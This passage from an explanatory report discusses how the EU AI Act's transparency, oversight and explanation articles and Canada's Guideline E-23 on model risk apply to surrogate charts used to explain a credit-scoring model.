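These articles set no minimum fidelity for a surrogate, but an underwriter who reads an outdated chart can hardly interpret f's output correctly, so a provider or lender that offers the chart as an aid to oversight would have good reason to test it. Article 86 seems to allow a more simplified account than the phrase "actually applied" does, but the account must still give the main elements of the real decision.

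All four articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the chapter that contains Articles 13, 14 and 26, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a lender has to check the current version of the Act for each article separately.

Guideline E-23, from Canada's federal financial supervisor, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers how banks and insurers manage the risks of their models, including AI, and does not give customers a right to reasons. Its definition of a model includes statistical and machine learning methods that turn input data into results. A chart fitted to f's outputs arguably meets that definition, although the guideline is not written with surrogates in mind. If the chart counts as a model, a Canadian bank would have to review it before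 using it and monitor it afterwards, as the bank does with f.
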